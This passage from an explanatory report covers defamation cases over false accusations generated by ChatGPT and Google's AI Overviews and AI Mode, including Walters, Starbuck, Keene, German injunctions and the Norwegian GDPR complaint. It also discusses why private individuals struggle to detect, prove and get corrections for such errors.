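| Munich case against Google | Two publishing companies | Court issued an injunction in May; Google announced an appeal in June |
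| Aachen case against Google | Doctor and former professor | Court issued an injunction in autumn |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Activist, a public figure | Going ahead after a ruling in July |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Author and television producer, a limited public figure | Partly going ahead; amended complaint in October |
| LTL LED v. Google, Minnesota | Company | Returned to state court in January |

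The claimants in the American cases are suing for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Under American law, a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, while a private person may only have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

### A radio host and a reader who didn't believe it

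In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes what followed. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link Riehl had supplied. After repeated attempts, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

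Walters sued, and the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and what Riehl already knew. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone malicious. He also admitted he had suffered no damage, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

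The ruling on negligence matters most for private people, because Walters would have lost on that ground even if he had been a private figure. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered nothing to contradict this. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was itself negligent. The court rejected that argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, regardless of how much care it took. A private person in a similar case would therefore need evidence of a more specific failure, such as ignoring a complaint. The decision comes from one trial court, and judges elsewhere have already declined to follow it, finding their cases different.

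### Two claimants who warned Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI products generated between August and October 2025. The statements include accusations of rape, an assault conviction, and abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Starbuck hasn't yet had to prove anything, because at this stage a judge assumes the claimant's account is true and asks only whether the claim could succeed, which is a low standard in Delaware.

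Unlike Walters, Starbuck complained first. He had been contacting Google about false statements since December 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that these warnings could support a finding of actual malice. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that any reader believed the statements, so a claim there can succeed even if the reader was sceptical, as Riehl was.

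Two of Starbuck's other allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. It generated a figure of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him, and a statement that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. The judge accepted both allegations as possible for now. The output is weak evidence for either, because a chatbot that invents an ex-wife could also invent these claims. Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta and dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

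James Keene's case concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's software writes above ordinary search results. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, then worked with the FBI inside prison to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, as dramatized in the television series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, people who searched for Keene's net worth, or for whether he was alive, read that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such statement (Reason, *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim*, 2026).

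These errors seem to occur when a model draws on a real association. Keene's name appears in print mostly alongside a suspected serial killer's. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a similar case, in which ChatGPT described a veteran court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about. Lawyers, police officers, witnesses and victims could face the same risk, and counting mentions won't protect them, because their names do appear alongside the crimes.

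In September 2026 the federal court in Illinois let Keene's claim go ahead over three of the four summaries. Google relied on the Walters decision, but the judge saw a clear difference between a journalist who had repeatedly seen a chatbot fail and an ordinary person doing a basic search. Linking to an accurate page didn't defeat the claim either, because many users wouldn't read it. Google also pointed to its warning that AI Overviews may contain mistakes, but Keene disputes that the warning appeared, so the court left that question for later.

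Keene says that he complained three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time. On 14 October 2026 he filed an amended complaint with further examples, the latest from 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The amended complaint seeks at least $2.5 million in one place and apparently $250 million in another. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny's article appeared.

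### Quick injunctions in Germany

German courts have acted faster, though so far only in preliminary proceedings. In January 2026, people who searched for a German publishing house together with the word for "scam" saw an AI Overview containing the accusation that it lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The publisher and a subsidiary, which sells books and magazines on technology and history, said the software had confused them with unrelated firms. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

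On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, forbade Google to repeat a list of specific claims about the two companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and rejected a small part of their request. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protections that cover search engines and hosts of other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the summaries are in Google's own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave people with no remedy against machine-generated falsehoods. In June, Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

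The last of these reasons applies especially to obscure people. Someone harmed by a false statement can pursue its author if it came from a web page, but only the company that runs the model if the model invented it.

In a second German case, on 28 August 2026, a colleague alerted a doctor who had until recently been a professor at a university hospital to an answer about him in Google's AI Mode. This part of the search engine, which writes longer replies, had attributed to him the suspension, criminal conviction and several employment disputes of another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google that day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed, and differently worded searches produced similar texts. The regional court in Aachen then issued an injunction, less than seven weeks after the colleague's alert (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet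 für den KI-Modus*).

An injunction of this kind stops particular claims but doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done. It is also poorly suited to software that writes a new text for each search. A court can list the false claims a person has found, but the software may generate a different false accusation next time.

### The Norwegian complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen comes closest to the little-known people whom most of the research studies. He lives in Norway, holds no public office and has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data-protection authority (noyb, 2025).

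The invented story correctly said that Holmen has three sons and that his home town is Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the real one. Nobody has shown how ChatGPT produced these details. They may have come from text about him, or they may have matched by chance, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Either way, true details make a false story more believable to neighbours and make it harder to argue that the story is about someone else.

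The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Someone who uses this rule doesn't have to prove malice or lost income. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data in the meantime and to consider a fine.

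European rules generally give the lead on a complaint to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was too small to count as one, but by the end of June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

It's unclear what form a correction should take. According to heise online, when noyb complained about a wrong date of birth in 2024, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the data. A block makes the model refuse questions about a particular name. This works fairly well for an unusual name like Holmen's, but blocking "John Smith" would stop the model from answering questions about thousands of people. Fine-tuning the model on the facts of Holmen's life would put more of his private details into it,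 and models learn isolated facts slowly in fine-tuning. Training it to decline questions about private individuals would probably serve him better.

ChatGPT can now search the web, and it no longer repeats the murder story when someone asks about Holmen. This solves the immediate problem, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The original conversation still existed when noyb filed the complaint.

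### A lower bar, but fewer means to reach it

A private American in Holmen's position would have less to prove than Starbuck or Keene. In Tennessee, for example, negligence in failing to check a statement can be enough for a private plaintiff, whereas a public figure needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. Part of the reasoning is that public figures can publicly rebut false claims, as the Georgia court noted Walters could do through his large radio audience.

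The same lack of an audience makes that advantage harder for a private person to use. The first difficulty is finding out about the error. Holmen found out because he happened to ask about himself, and the doctor in Aachen because a colleague noticed. Suppose a chatbot makes a false accusation in 5% of its answers about someone. If that person asks ten times, there is a 60% chance that the accusation will never appear. If 200 other people each ask once, about ten of them will read it.

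Reproducing the error is also difficult. The Munich publisher got two different texts from searches six days apart, and Google's software later wrote a third that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The correction helped the publisher's reputation, but someone without dated screenshots of the earlier texts would have had nothing to show a court. Companies may keep records of what their systems generated, but an outsider would normally have to sue to see them.

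Getting a correction can depend on who is asking. When Starbuck complained in a public post that tagged Google's chief executive, an employee contacted him the same day. Holmen received a standard reply from OpenAI, and the Aachen doctor received a refusal. By Starbuck's account, the false statements continued even after Google contacted him. The employee wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. But Starbuck's messages and letters documented that Google knew about the problem, which helped his case continue.

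Private people may also struggle to prove how much an error harmed them. The company LTL LED says that customers cancelled contracts after Google's software generated a false statement that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the business. It is claiming more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. If an employer reads a chatbot's false answer about a job applicant and rejects them without explanation, the applicant has no cancelled contract to use as evidence and may never learn the reason.

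These obstacles also weaken developers' incentive to make models decline. Suppose a correct statement about a person does 1 unit of good and a false one does 9 units of harm. The model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. But if only one false statement in a hundred leads to full compensation, each one costs the developer 0.09 units on average instead of 9, and answering benefits the developer at any confidence above about 8%. For the 800 questions about sparsely documented people, with 120 right answers and 680 wrong ones, the total value is −6,000 units for everyone affected but about +59 for the developer. Regulators and bad publicity also give developers reason to avoid errors, but they too depend on somebody noticing. A developer could check for errors itself by regularly asking its model about consenting private individuals and counting the accusations the model invents.
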